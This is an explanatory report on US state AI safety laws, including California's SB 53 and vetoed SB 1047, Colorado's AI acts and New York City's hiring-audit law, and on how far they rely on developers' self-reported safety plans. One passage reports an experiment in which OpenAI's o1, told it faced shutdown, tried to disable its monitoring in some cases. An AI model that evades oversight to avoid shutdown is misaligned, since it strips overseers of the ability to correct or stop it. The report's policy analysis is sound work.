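# US state AI safety laws before 2026 and their reliance on developers' self-reported safety plans

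## What a safety plan is and who checks it

A safety plan is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI describes how it will look for severe dangers in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Companies began publishing such plans voluntarily in 2023. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring them from developers of the most powerful models, but left most of the content to the developers. A company must write a plan, publish it, follow it and report its own failures to the state. The state therefore judges the company using information the company supplies, which is called self-reporting. If the state learns about a model only from its developer, it has little other information with which to check the developer's account.

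### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The laws concern general-purpose AI models, which learn from broad data and can do many different tasks, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Legislators wanted to cover only the most capable of these, called frontier models. Because a company cannot test whether a model is among the most capable before building it, California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

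A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers as the model works through its data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 such chips roughly a year.

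Heim and Koessler's main reason for counting operations is that the count correlates with a model's abilities. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make fewer errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to have wider abilities. A developer can also estimate the count before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. The company that rents out the chips could, in principle, confirm the total.

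The measure is still crude. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Developers can also make a model more capable by spending more compute each time it runs, for instance by letting it reason longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute thresholds, found that none of the rules it examined attached any duty to this use of compute. Heim and Koessler accept most of this and recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, also advised against using compute alone.

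The compute threshold will also cover more models every year. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was probably Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

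*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report. The developer therefore also supplies the number that decides whether the law covers it.

### The harms these laws address

California's SB 53, the first law to make safety plans compulsory, targets what it calls catastrophic risk. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;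 or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover ordinary errors, however common, or unfair decisions about job applicants.

Legislators based the law on test results and expert judgement, not on a disaster of this size. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that OpenAI believed its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. They also cited a loss-of-control experiment in which an earlier OpenAI model, o1, was led to expect a shutdown if it pursued its goal, and tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. They wrote that some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought large-scale harm could come within months.

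### The parts of a safety plan

Suppose a company called Larch is training a model that knows a great deal about biology. Under Larch's safety plan, the model must not enable someone with an undergraduate biology degree to produce a dangerous pathogen that they could not have produced with a search engine. This limit is called a capability threshold. The plan also describes a test in which forty graduates try to grow a harmless stand-in microbe, half with the model's help and half with only the internet. If the group with the model succeeds at twice the rate of the other group, the model has crossed the threshold.

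If the model crosses this threshold, Larch may not release it until a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens and the company has tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. The plan also names Larch's chief safety officer as the person who reads the results, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and signs or refuses the release.

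Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the core of a safety plan as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot achieve that protection should pause. They say a good plan also states the maximum risk the company will accept, includes a search for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and specifies who verifies that staff have followed it.

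Not all real plans contain all of these parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the plans of twelve companies. It found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven committed the company to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. This matters because a tester who asks clumsy questions, or who leaves the model's refusals in place, can get a reassuring result from a dangerous model.

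Larch has the same freedom at every step. It chose a test with forty graduates and a threshold of doubling the success rate, but it could have chosen ten graduates and a tripling. Its own staff run the test, and its own officer reads the result. Larch's website states that the model stayed below the threshold, but a member of the public would need the test records to judge how reliable that statement is.

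Companies had this freedom from the start, because the plans began as their own policies. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, suggested the idea, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to act on it. The first version of its plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), took effect on 19 September 2023.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do the same, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under their pledge, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety plan before the next summit, in France. Each would also define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The pledge set no penalty for breaking it, and companies were to explain how,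 "if at all", outsiders took part in checking them. By December 2025 the twelve companies in METR's comparison had published plans. The California legislature acknowledged the practice in SB 53, but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

### Four ways to check a developer

Once a plan has legal force, someone has to check whether the developer followed it. The law can rely on the developer's own report, inspection by the state, an audit by an outside body, or liability after harm. All four need evidence that the developer holds first, and they differ mainly in who else gets to see it.

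Self-reporting requires the least work from the state. Larch already has its test results, its security records and its officer's decision, and it sends the state a summary or posts one online. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so disclosing it adds little burden. But the reader sees only what the company chose to write down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) warns that developers may also be reluctant to disclose facts that increase their legal exposure. It suggests protecting them from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.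 Such penalties deter misreporting only if someone is able to detect it.

A state inspector could ask Larch for the raw scores, visit its offices and question the people who ran the test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says this takes the power to demand information, investigate on site and require audits. It also calls for expert staff, since officials who know much less than the industry may enforce weakly or come to serve its interests. Under a stricter system, licensing, Larch would need the government's permission before release, much as a drug company does. The paper would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules cannot control.

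Inspections can miss models that a company uses only internally, because an inspector has to know that a system exists before asking about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems a developer has, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Outsiders can at least test models that are sold to the public.

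In an audit, a private body with the necessary expertise does the examination. Larch's auditor might rerun the biology test with graduates it recruited itself, or read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of computing power allocation and governance, and interviews with staff. They compare this to the confidential material that companies already show their financial auditors.

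An audit's value depends on that access and on who controls the auditor, so an outside auditor's name on a report is weak evidence that anyone independently checked the company's claims. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish a contractor hired by the developer from a third party with no commercial tie to it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor still relies heavily on the company's own statements. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

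*From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists lawsuits for damages and administrative fines among the measures available after something has gone wrong. If Larch's model helped someone start an outbreak, the victims could sue. They would have to show what the model contributed and what the company knew. A court could order Larch to hand over its emails and test records, so a lawsuit can uncover more about a company than a published summary does. The threat of a lawsuit may also make Larch more careful beforehand. But lawsuits are a poor way to learn whether a safeguard works when its failure could kill thousands of people.

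None of these methods removes the developer's advantage in knowledge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observes that developers have more information than regulators and get it earlier, and that some of their expertise is hard to pass on even when they are required to share it. Whistleblower protection helps a little, because an employee who has seen the biology test can reveal what the company's summary left out, but it depends on an employee with the right knowledge deciding to speak.

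### Why states acted, and who does what

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general AI safety law, although the federal government would usually set safety rules for a technology sold nationwide. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 had required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results, but his successor revoked it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as filling this gap and becoming a test bed for governing frontier models. California was an obvious state to take this role because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there. A state law of this kind can be pre-empted, meaning that federal law displaces it.

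A state legislature passes a bill, and the governor then signs it into law or vetoes it. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. The state Senate passed SB 53 in a final vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

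Under SB 53, only the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can seek the civil penalties that Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) describes. An attorney general who suspected that Larch had skipped its biology test would need evidence, and the best evidence would be in Larch's own files.

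## Laws on automated decisions in Colorado, Texas and New York City

Before California required safety plans, Colorado, Texas and Utah had passed laws on AI, and New York City had been enforcing one since 2023. These laws cover systems based on what they do, regardless of how much computing went into training them, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be covered. The Colorado and New York City laws mainly address discrimination, a much smaller and more common harm than the disasters covered by California's SB 53. Like SB 53, they relied on companies to judge their own systems, and researchers and state auditors have measured how that worked in New York City.

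### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in making one. Such decisions significantly affect someone's access to education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or what they pay for them. The act targets algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. This can happen unintentionally, for instance when a program learns from an employer's past hiring.

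Suppose a firm called Tallis sells a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain in Denver interviews only those who score above 70. Tallis is the developer, and the supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the program on real applicants. Colorado's act required both to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

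Tallis would first have to give the supermarket documents describing the program's foreseeable uses, the type of data it was trained on, its known limitations, how Tallis had tested it for discrimination and what Tallis had done to reduce that risk. It would also have to post a statement on its website listing the kinds of high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that the program had probably discriminated against applicants, or if the supermarket sent it a credible report of this, Tallis would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew was using the program.

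The supermarket would need a risk management policy that named the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. The act measured this policy against a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The supermarket would also need to complete an impact assessment, a written study of the program's purpose, data, performance, monitoring and risk of discrimination. It would have to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the program, and review each year whether the program was discriminating. It could do this work itself or pay a contractor, and the act did not require the contractor to be independent.

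A rejected applicant would be told the main reasons for the decision and could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The supermarket too would have 90 days to notify the attorney general if it discovered that the program had discriminated.

A company that met these duties earned a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If the attorney general sued, the court would assume that the company had been careful unless the attorney general's evidence showed otherwise. A company could also defend itself by proving that it had found its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, had fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

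The act let the attorney general require a company to hand over its risk policy, impact assessments and records within 90days, which would have revealed more than a published summary, but the company or its contractor would have written all of them. The duty to report discrimination began only when someone discovered it, so a developer that tested rarely would have had little to report. The yearly review reduced this problem for deployers, but the act did not specify how to conduct the review or how large a difference between groups was too large.

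### The lawsuit and the replacement

Colorado never put these duties into practice. They were due to begin on 1 February 2026. The legislature tried to revise them in 2025 but, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, agreed only to delay them until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued the attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the act. According to Jenner & Block, the company argued that the act compelled its speech, discriminated by viewpoint, regulated business outside Colorado, left key terms too vague and denied people equal protection of the law. The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government has directly taken part in litigation against a state AI law. The Justice Department focused on equal protection,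 objecting that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between races or sexes, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The act's definitions do contain such an exemption, for a company that uses AI to widen its pool of applicants.

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April. Weiser also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act never took effect.

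Colorado's replacement for its AI Act follows the recommendations of a bipartisan committee that the legislature set up amid worries about overregulation. It drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Other laws against discrimination still apply.

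The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still requires Tallis to tell the supermarket about the program's intended uses, training data and known risks. The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the program and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the part the program played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both companies must keep records for three years, but neither has to notify the attorney general when it finds discrimination.

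The state will therefore depend more on complaints from people rejected by a system. Each of them sees one decision, but this kind of discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. xAI's suit was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) appeared in May, and it could have delayed the start.

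### Texas and Utah

Texas's HB 149 (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI but does not require companies to assess their systems. Nobody may develop or deploy a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, infringe constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material. Government agencies may not use AI for social scoring. An unequal outcome alone does not prove intent to discriminate, so the attorney general needs evidence of what the company meant to do.

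After receiving a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand information about the system's purpose, training data, outputs, performance, known limitations and safeguards. The company writes much of this itself, as a "high-level description". Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through feedback or its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework or a similar one. The Texas law rewards companies for looking for problems, as Colorado's 2024 act would have done, but it requires much less than that act of companies that don't look.

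Utah's SB 149 (2024) required businesses to tell customers, if asked, that they were interacting with generative AI. It required people in licensed occupations to disclose this without being asked.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence of how companies behave under a disclosure law. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates that it uses the tool.

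The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

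For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had published an audit report.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gives to a score. An employer that has published nothing might not use a covered tool, might have decided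 that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding a bad result.

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 published audit reports would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer that published no audit has broken the law.

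They also wrote to the employers, with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but a search for audit reports would not have shown this.

The published results also look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, possibly most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but employers had a financial reason to do so. The fine for breaking the city law is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $547,500 over a year, while a federal discrimination case can cost far more.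 Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer the researchers' questions about the audit.

The study's sample was limited to employers that hire Cornell graduates, who mostly go into professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

A regulator with legal powers might have been able to interpret the silence, but the state Comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,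 by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audit services under the law, reports that in one case the caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including that some of the companies' auditors may not have been independent. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so its review could not catch employers that had published none.

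Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to look beyond complaints. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because silence is so hard to interpret under this law. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the auditors' 17 findings.

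Local Law 144 went further than Colorado's act by requiring an independent auditor, but the auditor cannot make an employer commission an audit or publish the result. Wright and colleagues recommend covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score, and publishing all the reports in one place. A compute threshold has a similar advantage because it does not depend on how a company describes its own decisions.

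### The free-speech and trade-secret objections

Some companies argue that the state has no right to demand certain disclosures. xAI made this argument in court in late 2025, when it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

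xAI's trade-secret argument is that good training data is expensive to find, and that a description of it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Once a company has posted a secret on its website, it cannot make the information secret again. The company told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and force it to give up something valuable without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and xAI counts its trade secrets as property.

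Colorado avoided much of this conflict by exempting trade secrets. Its 2024 act allowed developers to leave them out of their public statements, their documents for customers and their reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The law that replaced it also protects trade secrets, but a company that withholds information must say so. The company still decides first what to withhold, and a customer who learns that something is missing cannot tell whether it was a valuable method or an embarrassing test result.

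The free-speech argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have been more lenient towards rules that require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Much therefore depends on whether a summary of training data counts as this kind of statement, as a list of ingredients would. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. Without such laws, companies decide what the public learns about their systems.

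xAI made a broader free-speech claim in Colorado, where it objected to the duty to prevent discrimination as well as to the paperwork. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes its complaint that the state wanted to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". That objection concerns the answers xAI's chatbot, Grok, gives to users. It has less force against a law such as AB 2013, which requires a developer to describe its product but not to change it.

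On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility of winning is not enough for a preliminary injunction, so California can enforce the law for now, but the ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

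xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting California there on 22 July 2026, as the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records. The appeal could also affect SB 53, which likewise requires developers to publish information about their models.

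## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill of 2024

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, through SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models based on their size, regardless of their use. It would have required a safety plan, as SB 53 did a year later. It would also have barred developers from releasing models that were too dangerous and made them hire an outside auditor every year, neither of which SB 53 does.

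The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### The models it covered

As passed by both houses, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and estimated that this much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the most advanced models then had used about a tenth of the computing required, so the bill would first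 have applied to the next generation of models.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation.

The bill's definition of "critical harms" resembled SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it set no number for "mass casualties" and set the damage threshold at $500 million, half the figure in SB 53. It also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

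### The developer's duties

Before training its model, Larch, the imaginary company with the biology test, would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write and publish a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that Larch controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded, which Larch could not switch off.

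The plan had to be specific enough that an outsider could readily tell whether Larch had followed it. A promise to test the model carefully would be too vague, but a promise to halt the release if graduates using the model succeed at twice the rate of those without it would qualify, because anyone with the test records can compare the two rates. Larch could remove trade secrets and sensitive details from the public version, but the attorney general could demand the full plan.

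After training the model, Larch had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, Larch could not release the model, and could use it internally only to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Larch would therefore have broken the law by letting its own engineers write software with such a model, even if no customer had access to it.

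Larch would have decided whether the risk of a release was reasonable, without needing an official's approval. The attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. The court would have considered the quality of Larch's plan, whether Larch had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its plan compared with those of similar developers. That comparison would have given developers a reason to keep up with the best plans, but if every developer had tested poorly, poor testing would have looked normal.

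Larch's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use or release and every year afterwards. The statement would have described the harms the model might cause, the risk that the safety plan would not prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying. Larch would also have had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

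### Checks on the developer's word

Larch would have supplied the risk assessment, the signed statement and the incident reports. But the bill would also have given the state information from auditors, companies that rent out computing power and Larch's staff.

The annual audits were due to start on 1 January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported on whether Larch had met its duties, where it had failed, and whether the people responsible for compliance had real authority inside the company. Larch would have had to publish the report, with permitted redactions, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

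The audit would have been a much stronger check than a published safety plan, but it had weaknesses. Larch would have chosen and paid its own auditor. The Government Operations Agency would not have had to write binding rules on auditors' independence until January 2027, a year after the first audits were due. The bill did not require the auditor to rerun Larch's tests, although Larch's records had to make that possible. Because the audit was annual, Larch could have released a model in February that the auditor did not examine until December.

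The bill would have required operators of very large data centres to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for the attorney general for seven years. The state could have compared these records with what developers told it about their training. But the records would have covered only customers, so they would have revealed little about a developer that trained models on its own chips.

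The bill's whistleblower protection was unusually broad. It covered employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who went to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill's other duties. The bill also required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and to send monthly updates to the person who complained.

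SB 1047 would have let a court fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million in computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. But these fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only failed to hire an auditor, the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply, but could not have sought these fines.

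### How the bill changed in the summer of 2024

In one respect, earlier versions of the bill relied on the developer's word far more than the final text did. They contained a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to decide this before training, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a "catch-22" because a developer could not test the model without training it and could not train it without first judging it safe. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model then had the same duties.

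The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its model onto other machines and treat the copy as exempt. Its version made audits compulsory, and from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final bill moved the audits up to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so an auditor could report a failure but not delay a release.

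In August, Wiener made a larger set of concessions to the industry. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It no longer required executives to sign their statements under penalty of perjury, and it limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger.

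Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have read developers' certifications every year and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Its rule-making duties went to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The amended bill gave no one the duty to read the certifications, so the state would have had no specialist office looking for gaps. In exchange, developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the division.

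### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it did not require companies to get a licence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited researchers in AI. The Assembly committee argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do, so the cost to a company that kept its promises would be small.

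The industry mostly opposed the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the legislature had adopted many of its proposed amendments and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day and supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company warned that the bill would drive talent out of California and that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. The argument for waiting for federal regulation also depended on Congress, which had still not acted when California passed SB 53 a year later.

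ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns. Opposition also came from Congress, where the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

The most substantial dispute was about responsibility for misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. Calvin answered that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

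That answer is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer loses control of it at release. Fine-tuning also takes relatively little data. The Assembly committee noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) of extra training, while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. A developer would therefore have had to judge, before release, what strangers could do to its model with very little effort. Some developers might have decided not to release their weights, as the open-source community feared. Supporters could reply that a developer should not release a model that a little fine-tuning can turn into a source of weapons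 advice.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large model performed them, regardless of whether its use involved a high-risk setting, critical decisions or sensitive data.

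He was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues later cited R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a capable model that needed less computing. The bill's drafters had partly anticipated such models by letting the Government Operations Agency lower the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If a dangerous model cost $120 million to train in 2024 and the price of computing then halved, a second company could train the same model for $60 million and escape the bill. Only the legislature could close this gap, and indexing the cost threshold to inflation would have widened it every year.

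This objection is a good reason to cover more models, but it only weakly supports the veto, which left the largest ones uncovered. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so the focus on large models was probably not his decisive objection.

Newsom's alternative was to judge a system's "actual risks", partly by where people use it. Colorado's 2024 act took this approach, which suits discrimination in hiring because the harm occurs when an employer uses the system. It suits biological weapons less well, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a chatbot that most people use for homework, and a thief can run stolen weights anywhere. A law could instead cover models based on how they perform on tests for dangerous abilities. But before release, only the developer and people it gives access to can run those tests, so a developer could keep its model outside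 the law by reporting a reassuring result. This would bring back much of the problem with the limited duty exemption.

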